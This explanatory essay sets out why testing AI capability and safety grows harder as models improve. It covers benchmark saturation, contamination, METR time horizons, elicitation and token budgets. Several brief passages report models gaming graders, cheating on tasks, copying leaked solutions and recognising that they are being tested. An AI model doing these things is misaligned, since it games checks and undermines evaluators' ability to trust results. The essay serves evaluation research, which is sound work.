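# Why evaluating capability and safety becomes harder as AI models grow stronger

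## What an evaluation measures, and what "harder" means

To evaluate an AI model, people give it a set of tasks and use what it does as evidence for a claim about it. The claim may be about capability (the model can repair faulty software) or safety (the model cannot help an amateur break into a company's network). Developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it. Outside groups also run their own, including METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A benchmark is an evaluation that uses the same tasks and scoring rule for every model, so that people can compare results. Some AI companies also have safety policies that base the precautions for a model on its results in tests for dangerous skills.

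Many evaluators find that their work gets harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's survey of the skills that matter for AI research, that these skills are "getting harder to measure". "Harder" here describes the tester's job. A test can have very hard questions and still be easy to run and mark. Evaluation becomes harder when testers need more time, money or ingenuity to support an equally strong claim, or when the same effort supports only a weaker one.

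### From a task to a claim

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary business software. It tests the model on a small hotel's booking program, which loses any reservation that begins on 29 February. The model gets the program's files, the hotel's complaint and an instruction to fix the bug. It also gets a command line and a scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and shows it the results. The model has a limit of one hour and a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

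The model ends its work with a message that the bug is fixed. The grader, in this case a program, then runs twelve tests the model has not seen. Three of them book rooms over a leap day, and the original software fails all three. The other nine check that what already worked still does. The attempt succeeds if all twelve tests pass, regardless of the model's message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with the example of booking a flight. An agent may write that it has booked one, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

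A model's results vary from run to run, so the company repeats the task ten times and counts seven successes. Whether a 70% success rate is good enough depends on the use. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, which is the figure that matters to a programmer who can discard bad attempts. The chance that all three succeed is only 0.7³, or about 34%, which matters more to a hotel that lets the model change its live bookings.

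The company does the same with fifty bugs and gets an average score of 62%. It would like to claim that the model can fix most bugs in business software, but this assumes that the fifty bugs resemble real-world bugs, that the hidden tests catch bad repairs, and that real users will give the model similar tools and a similar budget.

Each of these assumptions has failed in at least one evaluation. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer. Scores can also be too high. Human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, because of their quality or because they broke the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). AISI found that models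 solved around 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only when they could use ten million tokens or more. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that hardware set-up changed scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

The 2026 essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y is the vertical axis of a chart) argues that benchmark scores are good for ranking models and not for much else. According to the essay, a model with a higher score is probably better at the underlying skill, but a small difference in score could mean a large difference in ability, or the reverse.

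An evaluation is reliable if running it again gives the same result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench problems. They found that a score based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. An announced improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise. The remedy is to run the test more times and report the spread.

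An evaluation is valid if its score measures the property named in the claim, and repeating the evaluation does not make it more valid. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a test for social bias on which some of the company's models scored exactly zero, meaning no bias. The staff were pleased until a colleague who had helped create the test asked whether the models were answering the questions, which they were not. A model that never answered would score zero every time, so the result was highly reliable but not a valid measure of bias.

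In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and about half included any evidence of validity. Much of what is wrong with evaluation is therefore ordinary bad measurement, which testers could fix and which has little to do with how strong the models are.

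### Capability, propensity and safety

The hotel test measures capability, which is what a model can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying. Propensity is what a model tends to do when left to choose. To test propensity with the same software, the company could leave a file of guests' card numbers, which the repair doesn't require, in the folder and record how often the model opens it. The result would depend very little on skill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that proof that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it.

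A capability test is meant to measure the best a model can do, so it may be fair to train the model further for the task first. The same training could change the behaviour that a propensity test is meant to measure, which is how the model acts in the form its users will encounter.

To call a model safe is to claim that using it in a particular setting will not cause serious harm. That claim can rest on capability (the model could not do the damage), on propensity (it would not), or on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. A safety result from one setting is therefore not reliable evidence about another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous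 answers among more than 300,000 real interactions.

### What a success proves, and what a failure leaves open

When a model succeeds at a task, testers have a lower bound on its capability. After Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, broke through a simulated company network, AISI reported that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. AISI added that the simulation lacked defences that real networks have. One success can be a lucky guess or a memorised answer, but testers can check for this by reading the record of the attempt and giving the model a new task of the same kind.

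An upper bound on what a model can do has to be inferred from its failures, which can have many causes besides a lack of ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. On a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a fault in which data spills into memory where it does not belong. Another team, Project Naptime, then built a better scaffold. With it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times, so the original 5% was far below the model's upper bound.

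Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Under METR's (2024) guidelines, testers first run the model on practice tasks and sort its failures. Some are spurious, as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds and a little retraining would remove the refusal. Others look real, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Some fall between the two because they come from habits that help on one task and hurt on another, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. The testers fix what they can and move to new tasks. If a spurious failure occurs there, they fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success, while real failures still count against the model. METR described its sorting of failures as informed guesswork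 that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that testers have no clear point at which to stop, because there will always be another way to improve a model's performance. One sensible yardstick is the effort a motivated criminal would make. Barnett and Thiergart accept that yardstick in principle for misuse by people, since testers then only have to be better than the attackers. It doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester had found.

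Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. This is logically right but too strong in practice, because failing by a wide margin is evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model still cannot finish the easiest parts of an attack after weeks of skilled elicitation, a developer has good reason to think that it will not manage the whole attack. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", which seems the better description. But as models improve, the margin shrinks and a failed test provides less reassurance.

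### The argument in outline

The case that stronger models make evaluation harder runs in five steps.

1. A test informs only when its result is in doubt. In the units of information theory, a pass-or-fail result with even odds carries one bit. If the chance of a pass is 99%, the result carries 0.08 bits on average. Old tests keep a use as alarms, since a sudden failure on an easy task shows that something has broken, but they no longer tell good models apart.

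2. Stronger models remove the doubt from existing tasks, so testers need longer or harder ones. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tests is 12 hours, and AISI reported success rates near 100% on its longest tasks for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had held both models to 2.5 million tokens. Without that cap, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* relates, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail.

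3. Such tasks cost more to make and are harder to grade. A testing company told the reporters of Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client wanted a test built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. One such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000.

4. Stronger models are better at satisfying a grader without doing the task, and at recognising that they are in a test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, described both trends to Axios, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that recognition erodes trust in some results.

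5. The claims that matter for safety move from "cannot" to "would not" and "almost never". While a model fails at every part of an attack, its developer can argue from inability. After it succeeds, the developer has to argue from the model's propensities or from safeguards. One success is enough to show that a model can do something. No number of well-behaved runs shows that it never would, and the rarer the failure, the more runs it takes to find one.

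The first step is almost a matter of arithmetic. The fourth is the most open to challenge because it depends on propensity as well as capability. Better models can find more ways to cheat, but whether they use them depends on how developers train them.

But testers can use the stronger models too. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its models could write multiple-choice tests in minutes, whereas people needed days or months. People still had to check the tests. When METR examined GPT-5, an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that does not require testers to imagine every possible failure. It takes the openings of real past conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and audits the result. The method works least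 well when the model uses tools, because testers then also have to recreate the state of the outside world.

So far, AI models have been more helpful for running tests and interpreting the results than for inventing new tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

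Falling prices also help testers. Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so a test that was once too expensive to repeat becomes routine. This helps less with the newest models, because they succeed more often when given larger token budgets. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit.

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the argument, because a very hard task can still be graded mechanically. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for over 160 years. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to read it to know that it was correct. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as thezvi reports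 in *AI #196*. But this kind of checking requires an exact statement of what the proof should establish, which number theory already had. To check the hotel's booking program the same way, somebody would first have to write a full definition of a correct booking in the checker's language.

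## When models reach the top of the test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took a long time to saturate. It had done so by May 2026, according to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

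### What an easy question is worth

Exam designers can calculate how much each question adds to what they know about a test taker. Item response theory, the branch of statistics they use, gives every test taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty b. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

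The information in a result measures how much it narrows the estimate of θ. It equals the square of the curve's slope, which is how strongly p responds to ability, divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which is how noisy that result is. The slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p).

A task that the model solves half the time provides 0.25 units of information, the maximum. A task that it solves 98% of the time provides 0.0196, so 82 such tasks provide 1.6 units in total, about as much as six or seven tasks that it solves half the time. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. It is 0.79 for the 82 easy tasks, but would be 0.22 if the model solved each of them half the time. The information formula is symmetrical, so tasks that the model solves only 2% of the time are just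 as uninformative as those it solves 98% of the time.

In principle, a tester could make up for the lost information by using more tasks, since a thousand easy tasks carry as much information as 78 well-chosen ones. This works only if the marking is nearly perfect.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, so a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. No model can then score above 97% without giving some of the key's wrong answers. A model with a true success rate of 98% scores 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95.1%, and a model with a true rate of 99.5% scores about 96.5%. The better model makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is 3.5% compared with 4.9%, which looks like a modest improvement.

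The same 3% of bad keys accounts for a larger share of lost marks as models improve. For a model that knows half the answers, bad keys cause about 3% of the lost marks. For a model that knows 99.5% of them, bad keys cause about 86%, so anyone who studies its failures is mostly studying the test-writers' mistakes.

OpenAI ran into this problem with SWE-bench, which gives models bug reports from public software projects and grades their fixes with the tests that came with the original human fixes. In 2024 the company worked with software engineers to check 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review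 of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests were too strict. One problem requires a tool to read the type hints in Python code, but its tests call a function named get_annotation, which the problem never mentions, so a good fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for things that nobody requested, such as when a description covers one bug but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

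The faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. The slowdown was therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

Models also passed problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them depends on a parameter that the problem statement does not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that introduced the parameter. This is contamination, the leak of test items or their answers into training data. SWE-bench is highly vulnerable to it because its problems and solutions are in public code that developers use to train their models.

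To find out how far the leak had spread, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

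That recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the successor's 731 public tasks were broken too. The best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though a model that failed every broken task could score only about 70%. For 9.4% of the tasks, reviewers' main complaint was that incomplete fixes could pass. But they found another quarter of the tasks too strict, too vague or misleading, so the best model must have passed some that they considered unfair. It may have guessed well or copied solutions. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

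*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) combines saturation and contamination in one formula. A question's value is highest when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and falls in proportion to how much the question has leaked. Esposito and Zhang expect leaks to spoil mainly the easy questions, since specialists write the hard ones and fewer people see them. The SWE-bench audit suggests otherwise, at least for tests built from public material, because leaked knowledge helped on tasks that were otherwise almost impossible.

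Better models do make such faults easier to find. In the second audit, AI agents ran the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement on each task. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers who reviewed the same candidates counted 249. OpenAI notes that checks like these were previously too costly or impractical at scale.

### Measuring the length of a task

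METR's time horizon measures a model's capability as a length of time instead of a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Tasks can be any length, so the measure has no built-in maximum.

METR first contracts skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no usable timing, it relies on an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

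p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The variable t is the time a task takes a human, while h and β are chosen to best fit the curve to that model's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the exam designers' formula again, with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and an adjustable slope.

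Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which are close to the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes.

People often misread time horizons. METR (2026) explains that a horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish much faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly well-specified software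 work, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project.

### Where the clock runs out

The time horizon has no maximum, but a model can still reach the top of the set of tasks used to estimate it. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The extra tasks helped reduce the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

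Opus 4.6 used up that gain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that its time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

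METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new suite at random from the old one, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the curve again and repeats the process many times. Because a strong model fails few tasks, some draws leave out most of its failures, and the fitted curve stays high out to very long task lengths. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 55 or 66 hours is an extrapolation from the assumed shape of the curve.

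In March 2026 an analyst at METR tested how much that shape matters. In one experiment, the analyst counted every failure by Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell because the curve has a single slope. A few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

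A small group of tasks can also change a model's estimated time horizon substantially. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

The human times are also uncertain. The analyst estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably listed that way partly because somebody overestimated their length, and correcting for this might cut the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. The analyst was very unsure of that correction and thought the choice of tasks mattered more than any statistical choice.

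METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), varied how human times were treated and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Counting the people who had tried and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the reanalysis kept METR's tasks, and changing those has a larger effect on the doubling time. When METR moved to the 1.1 suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

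### Longer tasks, higher standards, no top score

The natural response to a saturated suite is to add longer tasks, which works until models catch up. With Time Horizon 1.1, that took one new release. Newsroom America reports that by November 2026 METR had built another suite with far longer, sometimes open-ended tasks. Each extension takes more work, because people have to write the tasks and others have to spend days doing them.

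The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that even tasks of a day or two are short compared with real software projects, which can take months or years. But he dismisses the worry that Mythos Preview has exceeded what METR's chart can measure. He calls the 50% success standard arbitrary and argues that the existing suite has plenty of room left if testers require 80% or 95%. He is right that there is room, since Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% is little more than an hour, well within the suite's range. An 80% standard is also closer to what a business needs if nobody will check the work.

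But a stricter standard measures reliability, not the limit of what a model can do. The 80% horizon comes from the same attempts and the same curve as the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about that limit. The limit is what matters for misuse, because an attacker who fails can try again. The 80% horizon is also no more robust than the 50% horizon. When METR's analyst tried a range of reasonable curves on Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon changed by a factor of about two, compared with 1.5 for the 50% horizon.

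The method is unreliable at a 99% success rate. With the same values as before, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result. If 3% of a test's answer keys were wrong, no honest model would reach 99% on tasks of any length.

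Tasks without a top score avoid some of this problem. Epoch AI recommends optimisation problems, in which a model has to make something as good as it can. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well it can carry out the later stages of training another AI model. A model that matches the human result on such a test can still score higher with a better solution, and a program can do the grading. Epoch AI takes a similar approach in mathematics, with a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check.

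These tests can still stop distinguishing between models. A program can only get so fast, and as solutions approach that limit, the differences between models may become smaller than the differences between two runs of the same model. The tests also cover only goals that can be scored with a number. More broadly, Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of the features that made the old benchmarks convenient, such as text-only questions, short tasks or easy grading. In one informal test, its staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%.

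### Joining old tests to new ones

If models eventually reach the top of every test, testers may still be able to compare them by linking old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each model has a capability, and the expected score follows the same S-shaped curve as before. On a benchmark with a slope of one, a model that scores 88% is two units above the difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable capability numbers if enough other models link the tests they took.

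Those links often rest on few models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the seven models that had results on both versions of METR's suite. If the new suite changed every horizon by the same factor, a plot of the new results against the old ones on logarithmic scales would have a slope of one. The slope was 1.21, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old suite corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. Costa calculates that detecting a distortion half that size, around 10%, would take about 31 shared models.

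Costa also compared MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models with scores on both. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 on one common statistical scale and 1.98 on another, so whether MMLU-Pro looked like a harder version of MMLU depended on the choice of scale.

An index cannot recover information that none of its tests contain. If the newest model scores near the top of every test, the index will still give it a number, but that number will depend on the shape of the curve, as the upper limits on the time horizons did.

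### Reading the work instead of the score

Two models can answer every easy question correctly and still differ in how they reach the answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, tested whether those differences can substitute for a harder test. The researchers used past models so they could check each prediction against existing results.

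The researchers divided recent history into half-years. For each one, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references and tried to predict the abilities of eight new models. They counted a question as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. They kept only the transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions, so that scores could not help with the predictions. They determined the models' true abilities, on a scale like θ, from their results on the remaining, harder questions.

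In the best method, an AI judge compared two transcripts at a time. The researchers then placed each new model on the scale using its comparisons with the reference models, whose abilities they knew. Across 16 models and four subjects, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline with no access to the transcripts. The method's estimates were therefore typically off by about half a unit, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the text or having a judge score one transcript at a time, did not reliably beat the baseline overall.

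However, the baseline was easy to beat. It predicted that every new model would have the average ability of the previous six months' models, and new models are usually better than that. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

The gains were clearest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity. The gains in science and mathematics were not statistically significant. The judge relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and hiding it multiplied the error by three or four in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a problem because companies often withhold the reasoning of their best models. Even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models that the team tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

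The method failed badly on models from early 2025, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for ordinary models from that period and 6.20 for reasoning models. The judge's estimates for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. If the scale works like the simple formula above, a reasoning model would solve 89% to 95% of the tasks that these estimates gave it a 50% chance of solving.

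The method did well when new models resembled old ones, but it underestimated models that a new kind of training had made much stronger, which is a serious weakness for safety work. Reading transcripts seems to be an easy way to rank similar models after a test has saturated, but it could not replace a harder test for a model built in a new way.

### Scores without equal units

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability, even a test with no upper limit, has equal units. On the Celsius scale, by contrast, one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Raw benchmark scores clearly lack equal units. The apparently equal units of Epoch's index come from the S-shaped curve that its designers assumed, and other curves can fit the same scores about as well.

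Time horizons are measured in a real unit, the hour, but Lewis shows that it gives strange results as a measure of ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If each minute were an equal step in capability, the move from 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis attributes this to the time people need, which rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. On METR's suite, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the total score, so fairly steady progress in points looks explosive when measured in hours.

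The objection also gives a reason to doubt that the time horizon and Epoch's index independently confirm each other, though both show progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis points out that both measures came to depend on a different set of tests around then, and that the newer tests seem to separate models more finely. Steady improvement could then look like acceleration on both measures. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

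These problems weaken claims about how fast AI is improving and forecasts that extend a line on a chart. They weaken rankings and claims about particular tasks much less, because whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, does not depend on the units of any scale. Lewis recommends asking such specific questions and answering them with specific evidence. For cybersecurity, that would include test results, recorded incidents, insurance premiums and the number of newly reported software flaws.

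## What it costs to test long tasks

Testers who extend a saturated suite with longer tasks pay for writing the tasks, timing people on them, running the model and reading what it did. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so a suite that challenges those models needs tasks that take a skilled person several days.

### Writing the tasks and timing people

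A test of long tasks needs days' worth of connected work for the model to do, a software environment to do it in, and a grader that accepts every good solution. GPQA needed only questions and answers, and it still cost about $100,000 to make.

The cost of timing humans is easier to estimate. Suppose a suite has fifty tasks of 32 hours each and the testers want two people to complete each one. That takes 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, or 80 working weeks, and would easily cost more than a million dollars. A million dollars would pay for those hours at about $310 each. But METR averages only successful attempts, so if half the attempts failed after the full 32 hours, the testers would have to pay for 6,400 hours, and a million dollars would cover only about half that rate.

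Two timings per task is a small number. METR's analyst gave a factor-of-three range for a single timing, and averaging two independent timings narrows it only to a factor of about 2.2.

Testers need human completion times only to express a result as a time horizon. They can save money by using rougher estimates of those times, or by skipping them if they only want to know whether a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a certain kind of network.

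It is also getting harder to find programmers who will work for days without AI help. Testers could let people use AI as they normally would and record the combined cost of the human and AI labour. But that cost falls as AI gets cheaper, so the same task would look easier in 2027 than in 2026.

Building a suite takes months, and models improve in the meantime. METR estimates that models' time horizons double every 131 days. At that rate, if writing and timing a suite's tasks took eight months, horizons would be about 3.6 times as long by the end as when the work began. Designers therefore have to plan for horizons well beyond those of current models.

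### Weeks of running, days of access

METR runs a model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs and several people have to review suspicious runs. METR does not have the capacity to test every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

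With enough computers, testers can start all the runs at once, but the evaluation still takes as long as the longest run. Elicitation adds to the wait, because each round of practice tasks has to finish before the next can start. If a model works on each task for four weeks, two practice rounds and a final test would take at least twelve weeks.

At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on a panel that models would soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely", and that testing a model could eventually take longer than training it, The Information reported in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*. This problem is still in the future because models work faster than people, so 32 hours of human work may take a model less than a day. It will come first in tasks where a model has to wait for the outside world, such as drug discovery, where it might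 spend weeks running experiments.

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan attributed these problems to the fact that access is voluntary, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

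Evaluators can get longer access when a company agrees to it. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But that investigation examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work, not whether a particular model was ready for release. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, which would give them more time, although the model would keep changing as they tested it.

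### Why a score needs a budget

A model given more computing power for a task can try an approach, see it fail and try another, so its score depends on when the testers stop it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with far larger token budgets than most tests allow. When a model filled its working memory, it continued from a summary of its earlier work. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and in half of the runs it learned after each one whether the answer was correct.

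They then plotted the share of runs that had produced a correct answer against the number of tokens used. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they plotted the average score. The table shows the average gain from extending each benchmark's usual budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
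| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets in software were already large and the study less than doubled them, so the small gains there do not mean that computing power is unimportant. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely moved when the budget rose more than 600-fold. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

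Some of the improvement came from telling models whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. That stricter rule is more appropriate when someone needs one reliable answer, as a patient does, than when they can see whether an attempt has worked, as a hacker can.

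To judge whether a curve had flattened by the end of the budget B, the researchers measured its final slope:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

The measure g is the gain in percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would bring if the curve kept its slope. If a score rises from 60% to 61.5% over the last doubling, g is 1.5/0.301, or about 5 points. The researchers treated a curve as nearly flat if g was below one point. g was still above one point for all six models on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and for all ten models on AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. Even at these large budgets, the scores were only a lower bound on what the models could do.

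A fixed token budget can also make tests understate both a model's time horizon and the pace of progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs grows in proportion to the time the task takes a person, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2, and a cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

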